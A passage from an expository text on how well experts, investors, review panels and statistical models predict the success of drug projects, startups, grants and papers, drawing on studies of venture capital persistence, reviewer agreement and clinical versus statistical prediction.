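*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) compared drug projects with and without genetic evidence linking the drug's target to the disease. Projects with such evidence were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase I to the market. The advantage was largest when the evidence came from inherited single-gene disorders, where researchers can usually be confident about which gene is responsible. It appeared mainly in phases II and III, which is to be expected if the evidence helps predict whether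 a drug works.

Multiplying the industry success rate by 2.6 overstates the chance of success for a project with genetic support, because the industry rate already includes such projects. If the average rate is 10% and one project in ten has genetic support, the rate is about 8.6% for projects without it and 22% for those with it. A team should therefore start a supported project at 22%, not 26%. It should also check whether genetics is the reason it already found the biology convincing, or it may count the same evidence twice.

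## Whether venture capitalists and angel investors can pick winners

Venture capitalists invest other people's money in young companies, while angel investors invest their own, usually in smaller amounts and at an earlier stage. Both can measure their results in money, but a high return doesn't show that an investor predicted which companies would succeed, because there are other ways to earn one.

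### Choosing, access and help

An investor's companies may succeed because the investor is skilled at ranking projects, and so backs better companies than other investors would have picked from the same applicants. They may also succeed for reasons other than ranking skill. Promising founders go to famous firms first, so those firms may have better companies to choose from. Investors may also improve companies after buying a stake, for example by helping them recruit managers.

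Skill at choosing companies, access to promising ones, and help after investing could each produce performance persistence, the tendency of investors who did well before to do well again. But the results should differ in other ways. If a firm chooses well, it should keep doing so when it moves into a new industry, and the companies it turns down should do worse than those it backs, even if they find money elsewhere. If success comes from access, a firm that was merely lucky at the start should also keep doing well, because founders can't tell luck from skill. If it comes from help, the firm's companies should do better than equally promising ones that took money from someone else.

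### From one fund to the next

A venture firm raises a new fund every few years, so researchers can check whether the return on one fund predicts the return on the next:

return on fund *N* = *a* + *b* × return on fund *N* − 1 + error

Kaplan and Schoar (2005) measured whether private equity firms that do well with one fund also do well with the next. Private equity includes both venture capital and buyout funds, which take over established companies. They found correlations of nearly 0.5 between the performance of consecutive funds, and close to 0.7 for venture funds alone, according to *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2018). Mutual funds, which buy shares on the stock exchange, show almost no persistence.

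The pension funds and endowments that supply the money couldn't have acted on all of this, because they usually have to decide on the next fund while the previous one is still running and its companies have only estimated values. Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues therefore repeated the test in an earlier version of *Has Persistence Persisted in Private Equity?*, using each fund's performance when the firm was raising its next one. Persistence nearly vanished for buyout funds but remained for venture funds. Their data covered 1,329 venture funds launched between 1984 and 2014, according to Wealth Professional's *Could PE managers be pulling a fast one on performance persistence?* In the published version, which uses data up to December 2020, Harris and colleagues still call venture performance "remarkably persistent" when they compare the funds' later results.

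### How much of the record is luck

A firm's consecutive funds often overlap for several years, so the same boom can raise the returns of both. *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance* (Korteweg and Sørensen, 2017) separated this effect from lasting differences between firms and found that it accounted, on average, for 44% of the apparent persistence in performance.

Their method compares how much results vary between firms with how much they would vary by chance alone. An earlier version, Korteweg and Sorensen (2014), illustrates it with 60 firms that make two investments each, where half of all the investments succeed. If all the firms were equally good, about 15 would have two successes, 30 would have one and 15 would have none. If the actual counts are 20, 20 and 20, the firms probably differ in skill. Even so, two successes are an unreliable sign of skill. If the firms' true success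 rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a firm with two successes has a 70% chance of being in the best third.

Using data from real funds, Korteweg and Sørensen estimate that firms in the top quarter earn their investors 7 to 8 percentage points a year more, after fees, than firms in the bottom quarter. This estimate is an average across all types of private equity, and it doesn't show how far the top firms beat the market. It also counts any lasting advantage as skill, including a famous name that attracts better companies.

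Luck matters more in venture capital than in other kinds of private equity. In the 2014 version of Korteweg and Sørensen's paper, lasting differences between firms account for about 15% of the variation in buyout funds' returns but only 3–4% of the variation in venture funds' returns. A venture firm that truly belongs in the top quarter has a 37% chance of ranking there after five funds, compared with 25% if results were pure luck, and a 53% chance after 50 funds. Korteweg and Sørensen conclude that an investor would need to see at least 25 past funds to identify a top venture firm with reasonable certainty, which would take 50 years at one new fund every two years.

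This does not necessarily contradict Harris and colleagues, who asked a different question. As with NIH percentiles, a weak predictor for any one firm can still be useful across many. A pension fund that invests in twenty venture firms with good records may do better than one that ignores records, even though several of the twenty were just lucky. The two teams also used different data, and the size of the effect is uncertain. In the 2014 version's data, each extra percentage point of annual return on a venture fund predicted only about an eighth of a point more for the firm's next fund, much less than Kaplan and Schoar's result would suggest.

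### Early luck and better deals

Nanda and colleagues looked at individual investments instead of funds, using US venture deals made between 1961 and 2008. They mainly counted an investment as a success if the company went public, which about one in five did. For each additional success among a venture firm's first ten investments, the success rate on its later investments was 1.6 percentage points higher. One more success in ten is a difference of ten points, so about five-sixths of a firm's early lead disappeared, though the rest could last a decade or more.

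About half of this persistence came from where, when and at what stage firms invested. A firm that started in a booming industry did well and often stayed there while the boom continued. To find out whether ability explained the rest, Nanda and colleagues predicted each firm's early success from the results of other firms that had invested in the same industry, state, stage and year. This prediction excludes any talent the firm had for picking companies within that group. Higher predicted success was followed by just as much later success as higher actual success was, so investing early in a market that was doing well seems to have been enough to produce later success.

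Firms with early successes were no better than other firms at choosing which unfamiliar industries and regions to enter. But they shifted toward investing in later rounds, when a company's prospects are clearer, and alongside more co-investors, who brought them further deals. After Nanda and colleagues adjusted for these changes, most of the remaining persistence disappeared. They also cite Hsu's finding that founders accept a lower price for their shares from a prestigious investor.

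This is good evidence that access matters, but it doesn't rule out skill at choosing companies, because the test only explains why success persists, and a firm could have some skill that adds little to persistence. Going public is also an imperfect measure of return, because it doesn't account for what the investor paid. Firms that move to later rounds should see more of their companies go public, but they also pay more for their shares.

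Cong and Xiao's theoretical model, in *Persistent Blessings of Luck*, assumes that all fund managers are equally able. Investors give recently successful managers contracts that encourage more innovative projects, and the most innovative founders then go to those managers, so early luck leads to better results later. The model shows that success can persist without differences in skill, though not that this happens in practice.

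The best evidence on the other side comes from comparing partners at the same firm. Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf found large and lasting differences in their performance, as Nanda and colleagues report. The firm's reputation can't easily explain these differences, because the partners share it. However, founders may seek out a particular partner, and some partners may be better at helping companies. Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf didn't try to separate these explanations.

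### One firm's scores for the companies it funded

Scores that investors gave before they invested are a more direct test of whether they can pick winners. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, obtained such scores from a large and successful venture firm, whose partners had scored each company at the time of the first investment. The correlation between the scores and the eventual return was 0.1. Companies that returned more than three times the investment had received similar scores to those that lost money.

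The study covers only companies that the firm funded, so range restriction is severe. If the firm had funded the top 1% of companies by score, roughly the usual share for a venture firm, the correction formula would turn a correlation of 0.1 among funded companies into about 0.3 among all those considered. That assumes the scores predict equally well across their whole range, which nobody has checked. Still, the result mainly shows that the partners couldn't rank the companies they funded, and is weak evidence about whether those companies were better than those they turned down.

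Kerr and colleagues also cite the pattern of returns as evidence that even knowledgeable investors can't recognise the next Google in advance. Of US companies that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2009, about 55% lost money for their investors, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all the money returned. The losses show that investors couldn't identify the failures in advance, or they would have kept their money. But a skilled investor would also have many failures if the best available investments were unlikely to succeed but would return a very large amount if they did.

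### A firm that kept records of the companies it rejected

Unlike Kerr and colleagues, Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, had the records of a Chicago firm that also tracked the companies it rejected. Between August 2015 and December 2021, the firm considered 8,815 deals with very young companies. It analysed and scored 366 of them in depth and invested in 114. Jang and Kaplan looked up how much venture capital each company had raised by March 2024.

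The table leaves out companies that the firm rejected for being too far advanced or outside the US Midwest.

| Outcome | Not scored | Scored but not funded | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 5,041 | 244 | 114 |
| Raised at least $1 million | 24% | 61% | 88% |
| Raised at least $10 million | 7% | 15% | 32% |
| Raised at least $25 million | 3% | 5% | 13% |
| Raised at least $50 million | 1% | 2% | 4% |
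| Counted as unsuccessful | 56% | 32% | 26% |

The funded companies were more than four times as likely to raise $10 million as those the firm hadn't scored. The firm's own money can't account for this directly, because its first investment averaged only $110,000. The companies in the middle column are even better evidence of selection, because they did much better than the unscored ones without any of the firm's money.

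The final choice of which scored companies to fund is harder to interpret. Jang and Kaplan think the firm's help probably doesn't explain the funded companies' success, because the firm didn't focus on giving operational advice. But it did help its companies raise more venture capital, which is the study's main outcome. The funded companies failed less often than the scored companies the firm passed over (26% against 32%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The failure measure also depends partly on fundraising, because it counts a company as unsuccessful if it hasn't been bought and hasn't raised money since 2020.

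Measuring success by later funding also misses some winners. One of the firm's companies sold for almost 70 times what the firm had invested, but Jang and Kaplan's measure counts it among the companies that failed to raise $1 million. If the firm had invested the same amount in every company, this one would account for about a quarter of the total value of the investments for which Jang and Kaplan report returns.

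Among the companies the firm scored, the individual scores for team, product, market and prospects for a later sale or funding round only weakly predicted success. The product score had a correlation of 0.15 with raising at least $10 million and 0.10 with raising at least $25 million. The team score had correlations of 0.15 and 0.03. Jang and Kaplan conclude that a good team helps a company raise its first million, that product and market matter more for big successes, and that the firm probably gave the team too much weight.

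That conclusion is plausible but shaky. Only about 26 of the scored companies raised $25 million or more, so different outcomes at a few of them could change which score looks best. The team and product scores correlate almost equally with raising $10 million, and a difference appears only after statistical adjustments. It also isn't clear that the firm overweighted the team. When Jang and Kaplan adjusted for industry and date, the product score still predicted which companies the firm funded, but the team score no longer clearly did.

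They also found that companies with high scores for both product and market were more likely to raise large sums than the companies the firm chose. Choosing companies this way would be an easy improvement if the pattern held elsewhere, but they tested the combination on the same companies in which they found it, much as Bronnenberg and van Engelen did with their minimum scores for Dutch products.

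### Judging start-ups from a short summary

A mentoring service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) offers a cleaner test, because the judges had no money to give. A staff member writes a short, plain summary of each startup idea, with little information about the founders. Volunteer mentors, mostly experienced entrepreneurs and executives, read it and say whether they would like to work with the company. Strong interest from mentors is unlikely to cause success, because founders never learn how many were interested and get a team of two to four mentors regardless.

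Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2020), in *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, studied 537 ventures and 251 experts. The experts could tell better ventures from worse ones in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in consumer products, consumer web and mobile, or business software.

A 2015 draft, *Are "Better" Ideas More Likely to Succeed?*, gives more detail on a slightly larger set of 652 ventures. About 22% reached regular sales. A venture that attracted one standard deviation more interest from mentors than average was about five percentage points more likely to do so, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.13. After adjusting for industry, patents and other facts about the venture, the difference was just under four points, so the mentors' interest added a little to what those facts alone would predict.

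They were also better at identifying good ideas than bad ones. Within each industry, the three-fifths of ventures that drew the least interest had similar chances of success, and the chances rose only above that group. Li and Agha found a similar pattern in NIH grants.

The draft also helps explain the result of Kerr and colleagues. The mentors' interest predicted success across the whole group of ventures, but not among those that later received money from professional investors. Range restriction is a likely reason, although only about 120 ventures had such funding, so a modest relationship would have been hard to detect.

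### Why research-heavy companies may be easier to judge

Scott and colleagues suggest that reviewers of a medical device are judging roughly what the company will eventually sell, because the company is built around a patent or a laboratory result and changing direction would be expensive. A consumer app can become a different product within weeks, so judging the first idea may do little to predict whether the final product succeeds. Consistent with this, mentors' interest was most informative for research-heavy ventures that already had a patent application or came out of academic research.

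Other studies fit this account. Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg followed 50 companies from their early business plans to their public listings, and found that the business usually changed less than the management. Half of the companies were in biotechnology, telecommunications or healthcare. Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws ran an experiment in which most of the companies were in information technology, and found that early investors responded more to information about the team than to signs of customer interest. Investors may be right to focus on the founders when the product is likely to change.

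None of this tests the explanation directly. A direct test would require recording how far each company moved from its original idea and checking whether the experts did worse on those that moved furthest. Howell's energy study is another reason for caution, because officials' rankings did not predict outcomes in a technical field. However, those rankings seem to have covered only fundable applicants.

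Some investors may still be able to judge software companies. The Chicago firm invested mainly in business software, consumer companies, digital health and financial technology, and it picked companies that raised more money. It had much more information than the MIT mentors, including information about the founders. But success for its companies depended on the decisions of other venture capitalists, who may simply have liked the same things, whereas the MIT mentors had to predict whether customers would pay.

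Technical expertise didn't seem to give the mentors an advantage. In research-heavy fields, mentors' interest predicted success only when it came from those without a doctorate. But there were more than three times as many of these mentors as mentors with doctorates, so their combined opinion was less noisy. When Scott and colleagues instead compared similar-sized groups of mentors with and without any experience in the venture's industry, they found no clear difference.

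### Angel investors

Angel investors have reported good returns on average. *Returns to Angel Investors in Groups* (Wiltbank and Boeker, 2007) surveyed 539 American angels about 1,137 investments that had ended. The average investment returned 2.6 times the amount invested in about three and a half years. But 52% lost money, and the 7% that returned more than ten times the amount invested produced three-quarters of all the money returned. The average is probably too high for angels in general, because people who lost heavily may have left their investing groups or ignored the survey.

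Angels who knew the industry, and those who spent longer investigating a company, reported better returns. Knowledge and effort could improve selection, but industry veterans may also hear about better companies and give more useful advice, and angels may spend more time on companies that already look promising. *The Role of Prediction in New Venture Investing* (Wiltbank and Sudek, 2016) analysed more than 2,700 evaluations of 150 ventures and found that forecasts in business plans influence investors' evaluations, even though investors say they ignore them. How investors use the forecasts depends partly on their own experience as entrepreneurs, but this doesn't necessarily mean that those with more experience judge ventures better.

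Kerr, Lerner and Schoar studied selection more directly at Tech Coast Angels, a group of more than 300 investors. Nearly two-thirds of the companies that sought money from the group attracted no interest, according to Scott and colleagues. Among the companies the group funded, interest was only weakly related to later performance. Among those it didn't fund, companies that had attracted more interest were more likely to raise venture capital later. This second result may reflect tastes that angels and venture capitalists share, but it can't be an effect of the angels' money.

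It is much harder to establish whether an individual angel's skill lasts. The angels in Wiltbank and Boeker's survey had about two completed investments each. With two investments, an angel who picks at random has a 14% chance of at least one tenfold return, and an angel who is twice as likely to pick such a winner each time has a 26% chance, so a single big win is weak evidence of skill. Most angels never make enough investments to provide much stronger evidence. Venture firms make many more, but their records still mostly reflect chance.

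## How many reviewers to use and how to combine their scores

A project's score depends heavily on which expert reviews it. Averaging several reviewers' scores removes some of that luck, so adding reviewers is one of the simplest ways to improve a weak ranking. But averaging doesn't remove mistakes the reviewers share, and those mistakes may matter most for unusual projects.

### How much reviewers agree

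In 1981, Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon published a test of grant review at the US National Science Foundation (NSF). They had new reviewers score 150 proposals in physics, chemistry and economics, half of which NSF had funded. They calculated that the new scores would have reversed a quarter of NSF's decisions. They concluded that whether a proposal got funded was about half luck.

The "reversals" made an ordinary result look dramatic, as Harnad argued in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review* (1985). The old and new average scores correlated at 0.60 to 0.66. If two sets of normally distributed scores correlate at 0.63, about 28% of proposals will land in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other, so the reversals added no information beyond the correlation.

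Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, reported much worse agreement. They recreated NIH's review process with 43 scientists and 25 applications, and found that two reviewers of the same application agreed no more than reviewers of different ones. But NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, so the applications probably differed little in quality, and range restriction lowers agreement just as it lowers correlations with outcomes. In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications across the full range of quality, the average of about three scores per application had a reliability above 0.6, meaning that differences between applications accounted for more than 60% of the variation in those averages.

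*Why do reviewers disagree* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) provides a better basis for planning, with data on about 24,700 applications to four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the funders. It was lowest at the funder whose reviewers gave the same application the most similar scores, because that funder's applications all scored so alike that even small disagreements between reviewers were large by comparison.

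NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had separate committees judge the same papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2021 two committees made different acceptance decisions on 23% of 882 papers. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35% disagreement. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time. The results were similar in 2014, when the conference was less than a fifth of the size.

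The committees agreed least about the best papers. One picked 29 for special presentations and the other 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Random picks would have had about one in common. A paper usually needs both merit and generous reviewers to get a top score, so luck matters more in more selective contests.

### Agreement and accuracy

Low agreement among reviewers limits how well their scores can predict outcomes. If reviewers' errors are independent, the correlation between scores and any outcome can't exceed the square root of the scores' reliability. The maximum is 0.45 for a reliability of 0.20 and 0.71 for a reliability of 0.50.

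High agreement doesn't guarantee validity, though. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the example of two committees that would agree perfectly but choose badly because both accept whichever papers have the most references. Grant reviewers may do something somewhat similar. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, had 412 scientists score 48 NIH proposals and found that the scientists agreed most about the quality of the investigator. The researchers suspect this is because reviewers can easily count someone's publications and grants, whether or not the count predicts good research.

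Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, also checked how many citations that year's submissions had received after seven years. Review scores had a correlation of only 0.05 with citations (on a logarithmic scale) among the 414 accepted papers, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. They conclude that reviewers are better at identifying weak papers than strong ones.

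Part of this gap probably arises because the accepted quarter covers a narrower range of scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers should correspond to about 0.15 among the accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is two standard errors below that, so their conclusion is plausible but not certain. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted the citations of accepted papers better than their scores did, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also attracts citations.

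### What each extra reviewer adds

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* reviewers' scores when a single reviewer's score has reliability *r*:

reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If a single reviewer's scores have a reliability of 0.20, the combined scores of four reviewers have a reliability of 0.80 / 1.60, or 0.50. With sixteen reviewers, the reliability is 3.20 / 4.00, or 0.80. The last column of the table shows the resulting predictive validity if one reviewer's scores have a correlation of 0.15 with the outcome.

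| Reviewers | Reliability of the average | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.34 |

The first three extra reviewers raise the correlation by 0.09, and the next twelve raise it by only 0.06. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that the Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. They consider that many reviewers impractical for most funders. Funders could use fewer reviews by getting three or four for every project and then several more for those near the funding line, since extra reviews of a clearly strong or weak project will rarely change the decision.

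Other remedies seem to help less. Correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers is easy and fair, but differences in harshness accounted for only about 9% of the variation in scores at NeurIPS in 2014. Using specialists may even reduce agreement. In the Norwegian data, reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed about 15% more than others, possibly because they saw more to argue about or got the hardest applications.

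### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, so one person's overestimate tends to cancel another's underestimate. In the example above, 20% of the variation in a single reviewer's scores reflects the quality of the projects and 80% is error. Now suppose a quarter of this error is the same for every reviewer, perhaps because the whole field believes a mistaken theory.

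The reviewers will then appear more reliable, because their scores share 40% of their variation instead of 20%. For sixteen reviewers, the formula gives a reliability of 0.91 instead of 0.80. But the correlation between their average score and the projects' quality falls from 0.89 to 0.68, which is about what three or four independent reviewers would achieve.

The 2014 NeurIPS data may be an example of this. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after correcting for harshness, about half of the variation in individual scores was common to all of a paper's reviewers. If the reviewers' errors were independent, the average scores of two committees of three should have a correlation of 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. One possible explanation is that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other, which would make them agree more among themselves than with the other committee.

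Reviewers with different backgrounds should share fewer mistakes. Rietzler and Zhang (2026), in *Noise or Signal*, studied 91,423 evaluations of startups that had applied to a large accelerator, a programme that trains and supports young companies. The accelerator assigned evaluators partly at random. Among startups with high scores, panels that mixed investors with entrepreneurs and executives predicted later funding and survival better than panels from a single profession. The mixed panels' written comments also covered a wider range of issues.

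### Averages, discussions, champions and markets

Discussion lets one reviewer correct another's factual error, but it also lets a confident reviewer sway the rest. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) describes mock NIH panels in which discussion brought scores within each panel closer together but moved different panels' scores further apart. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before the authors replied and the reviewers discussed the papers, and 0.586 afterwards. If discussion had made the scores much more accurate, the correlation should have risen more.

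Group assessment looks more useful in venture capital. Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions*, obtained more than 18,500 scores from an American venture firm's accelerator. In the first stage, judges working alone gave 8–11% higher scores to startups whose founders shared their gender, ethnicity or school. This favouritism was much weaker when judges interviewed founders together and discussed them before scoring, and the group scores also led to better investments. The benefit may have come largely from the joint interviews, in which judges asked more about the business itself. A panel can get some of the advantages of both independent scoring and discussion if its members score independently, discuss facts and disagreements, and then score again in private.

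Some venture firms instead let a single enthusiastic partner, called a champion, approve an investment. Fitzgerald and Ray found that requiring consensus led to better picks on average, while a champion rule gave much more variable results and may have been better at finding the rare huge success.

When disagreement between reviewers is just noise, a champion rule, which picks projects by their highest score, predicts quality less well than the average score does. With four reviewers whose individual reliability is 0.20, the average score has a correlation of 0.71 with project quality. The highest score has a correlation of only 0.58, about the same as the average of two reviews. Wang's study of rejected machine-learning papers fits this, since picking papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as a lottery.

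Prediction markets combine opinions through trading. Participants buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's estimate of how likely the event is. Researchers have used such markets to forecast whether published findings in the social sciences would hold up when another team repeated the study. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four of these projects, covering 103 findings, about half of which held up. Market prices pointed to the correct result 73% of the time.

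But the market prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the results, and the average survey answers had a correlation of 0.56, so trading added very little to averaging people's answers. Replications also suit markets unusually well, because the organisers planned to repeat every study and expected results fairly soon. A company runs only the projects it selects, so contracts on the others would never pay out, and few people would want to wait ten years to collect on a drug.

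### Novel projects

Reviewers may share some mistakes about novel proposals. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a grant competition at a research university and assigned reviewers to proposals at random, which produced 2,130 evaluations. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, and they also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, perhaps because specialists notice more flaws. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the novel proposals got harsher reviewers. However, the study didn't follow the projects' results, so some of the low scores may have been deserved.

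Companies may have a milder version of this problem. Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating novelty*, studied R&D projects at a large professional services firm and found that moderately novel projects received the largest share of the money they asked for, while very novel ones received a smaller share. Panels were less favourable to novelty when they had heavy workloads and more favourable when their expertise was more varied. A company could therefore try giving its panels fewer projects at a time before it changes how it combines their scores.

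Adding reviewers doesn't reduce a bias they share. If every reviewer takes a point off for novelty, the average of sixteen scores will also be a point too low. Adding reviewers may even hurt novel projects, because a noisy panel sometimes funds one by luck, and a more precise panel with the same bias does so less often. Cortes and Lawrence similarly argue against pursuing consistency for its own sake, because they would rather a conference's mistakes didn't always affect the same type of paper.

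### When a split panel is a good sign

If most reviewers undervalue an unusual project but a few recognise its promise, the panel will be split. Some funders seem to look for such splits. At ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds high-risk energy research, programme directors don't have to follow the reviewers' ranking. Goldstein and Kearney (2018), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, found that directors favoured proposals that reviewers disagreed on, especially if at least one reviewer rated them highly. This preference alone isn't evidence that the projects turned out better.

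The best evidence that disagreement can predict success comes from startup competitions. *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success* (Gius, 2024) analysed 67 competitions in which judges scored 2,650 startups individually. Among startups with the same average score, those whose judges disagreed 20% more than average later raised about a third more money. They were also 2.5% more likely to reach $1 million in yearly revenue and no more likely to close down.

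Gius argues that an idea everyone likes is easy to copy, so the best opportunities are ones that only some people believe in. If so, disagreement should matter most for unusual ideas. Gius compared the startups' descriptions of themselves to measure how distinctive each one was, and found that disagreement predicted revenue only among the more distinctive half. It predicted fundraising in both halves, but this may be because many venture firms use champion rules, which tend to favor companies that divide opinion.

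Grant data don't show the same pattern. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* used the same 227 biomedical grants as Gallo and colleagues and found no link between reviewer disagreement and citations. The panels had a median of ten reviewers, so the study measured disagreement fairly well. But a proposal that several reviewers disliked would rarely have won funding, so the study provides little evidence about badly split panels.

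Even if Gius is right about startups in general, disagreement among judges is a poor guide to any single startup. When five judges score a project, chance alone typically moves the measured spread of their scores up or down by about a third, which is more than the 20% difference in Gius's comparison. Unanimity is not a much better guide. On 24 papers at NeurIPS in 2021, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

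The reasons for a split are therefore more useful than its size. Sometimes reviewers disagree because the proposal is unclear. In the startup competitions, disagreement fell by about 20% in later rounds, after founders had revised their applications in response to feedback. If one reviewer thinks that an experiment can't work and another disagrees, a calculation or a small test may settle the matter. A split is more promising when reviewers understand the proposal and agree on the facts, but disagree about whether an unusual approach will succeed.

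A funder can take a lone enthusiast seriously without adopting a champion rule by asking reviewers for probabilities and payoffs instead of scores. Suppose one of five reviewers gives a project a 10% chance of returning 100 times its cost, and the other four give it no chance. The average probability is 2%, so the expected return is twice the project's cost. A project that all five give an 80% chance of doubling the money has a lower expected return, 1.6 times its cost, but would score much higher on an ordinary scorecard.

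This calculation depends entirely on the enthusiast's 10% estimate. If the right figure is 2%, the average falls to 0.4% and the project is worth less than half its cost. Before committing much money, the funder could send the proposal to several new reviewers without telling them about the split. If none of them sees the same promise, the first reviewer's enthusiasm was probably noise.

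## Formulas and AI models compared with human reviewers

An organisation can also reduce the role of luck by using a scoring model's result as the final judgment, without adjusting it. Psychologists have compared such formulas with experts' overall judgments for more than 70 years, and the formulas have usually done at least as well.

### Why simple formulas match experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl began the comparison of experts with statistical rules in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He collected about twenty studies in which both had predicted the same things, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. The rules did at least as well as the experts in all but one. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts were substantially better in only 6–16% of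 the studies, depending on the analysis, and in many the two were about equally accurate.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed how crude the formula can be. One example in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) is a University of Oregon committee that rated graduate school applicants. The formulas used only test scores, earlier grades and the quality of the applicant's previous college.

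| Method | Correlation with later ratings by teaching staff |
|---|---|
| Committee's own ratings | 0.19 |
| Model fitted to the committee's ratings | 0.25 |
| Model fitted to outcomes, tested on new students | 0.38 |
| Random weights, all in the sensible direction | 0.39 |
| Equal weights | 0.48 |

The Canadian inventor programme provided two models that use the same criteria. One was fitted to the expert's decisions, which requires no data on outcomes, and predicts what the expert will conclude. The other was fitted to outcomes and predicts what happened to the projects.

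It seems odd that a copy of the committee should beat the committee. The reason is that experts apply their own rules inconsistently. They may weigh grades heavily in the morning and less heavily after lunch, or mark an applicant down because the previous one was brilliant. The fitted model keeps the expert's usual weights and drops these variations. If the variations have nothing to do with the outcome, then:

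expert's validity = model's validity × consistency

Consistency here is the correlation between the expert's verdicts and the model's predictions of them. If an expert applies a rule with a validity of 0.25 at a consistency of 0.76, the validity of the expert's verdicts drops to 0.19, which is the gap in Dawes's table. Fitting the model is like averaging many reviews by the same person, so it removes random error but keeps every bias.

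Equal weights did better still because the committee's weights were poor. Exact weights matter less than one might expect because good applicants tend to do well on several criteria at once, so any sensible weighting ranks them near the top. Weights fitted to a small sample also reflect chance patterns in that sample, which is why the outcome model did worse than equal weights on new students. The table includes only admitted students, and this range restriction lowers every figure, though not necessarily by the same amount.

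Meehl also described when to overrule a formula. A rule might predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. A reviewer who learns that a project's only chemist has resigned has the same kind of reason to overrule a formula. But experts see such exceptions far too often. In the Canadian programme, the analysts' departures from their usual pattern were no better than random noise.

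### Venture capital, business plans and drugs

Zacharakis and Meyer (2000), in *The Potential of Actuarial Decision Models*, had about 50 venture capitalists judge descriptions of ventures and fitted models to their decisions. The models beat every participant except one, who tied. Dawes would have predicted this, but the set-up favoured the models because the investors could judge only from listed facts. In normal work, they would meet the founders and call references. The study therefore shows that investors combine given facts inconsistently, but provides little evidence about how well they gather facts.

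Formulas did less well in a much larger test. Nearly 24,000 people entered a Nigerian business plan competition whose winners received about $50,000 each. McKenzie and Sansone (2019), in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success Is Hard*, compared the judges' scores, economists' simple models, and machine learning, in which a computer searches the data for predictive patterns. The judges' scores did not correlate with survival, employment, sales or profits three years later. The entrepreneur's gender, age, ability and line of business slightly predicted these outcomes. Machine learning offered no noticeable improvement, and every method predicted poorly.

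The judges and the models were both tested only on applicants who had passed an earlier round, so the weakest were already gone. A formula can remove noise from a judgment, but it can't extract information that isn't in the application.

Lyonnet and Stern's *Venture Capital (Mis)allocation in the Age of AI* (2022) reports results more favourable to machine learning. They trained an algorithm to predict new firms' performance using French administrative records, which cover firms whether or not venture capitalists backed them. Investors backed some firms that did predictably badly and passed over others that did predictably well. They favoured founders with traits that were more common among top performers, such as being male, highly educated, based in Paris and working in high technology, but gave those traits too much weight.

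This doesn't quite show that the algorithm would be a better investor. Some of the promising firms may never have wanted venture capital, or may have wanted a price that would have left investors little profit. A firm's growth is also different from an investor's return.

In *Machine Learning with Statistical Imputation for Predicting Drug Approvals* (2019), Lo, Siah and Wong trained models on several thousand combinations of a drug and a disease, with more than 140 facts about each. In pairs of one approved and one failed drug, the models gave the approved drug the higher probability of approval 78% of the time in phase II and 81% in phase III.

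The tasks differ, so that result isn't directly comparable with the oncologists' 52%, although it looks far better. The trial's outcome, its status and how quickly it had recruited patients were among the most useful facts, and no one knows these before a trial starts. The models are useful to a company deciding whether to continue after a trial, or to an investor buying a drug at that point, but they don't show that an algorithm could have picked the right trials to run.

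### Why fitted models go out of date

A model fitted to past projects assumes that the relationship between a project's characteristics and its chance of success will stay the same. Sometimes only the overall success rate changes. For example, the share of drugs that pass phase I has fallen, so a model fitted to older data would give probabilities that are too high, even if it still ranked drugs correctly. Updating the model's base rate corrects these probabilities.

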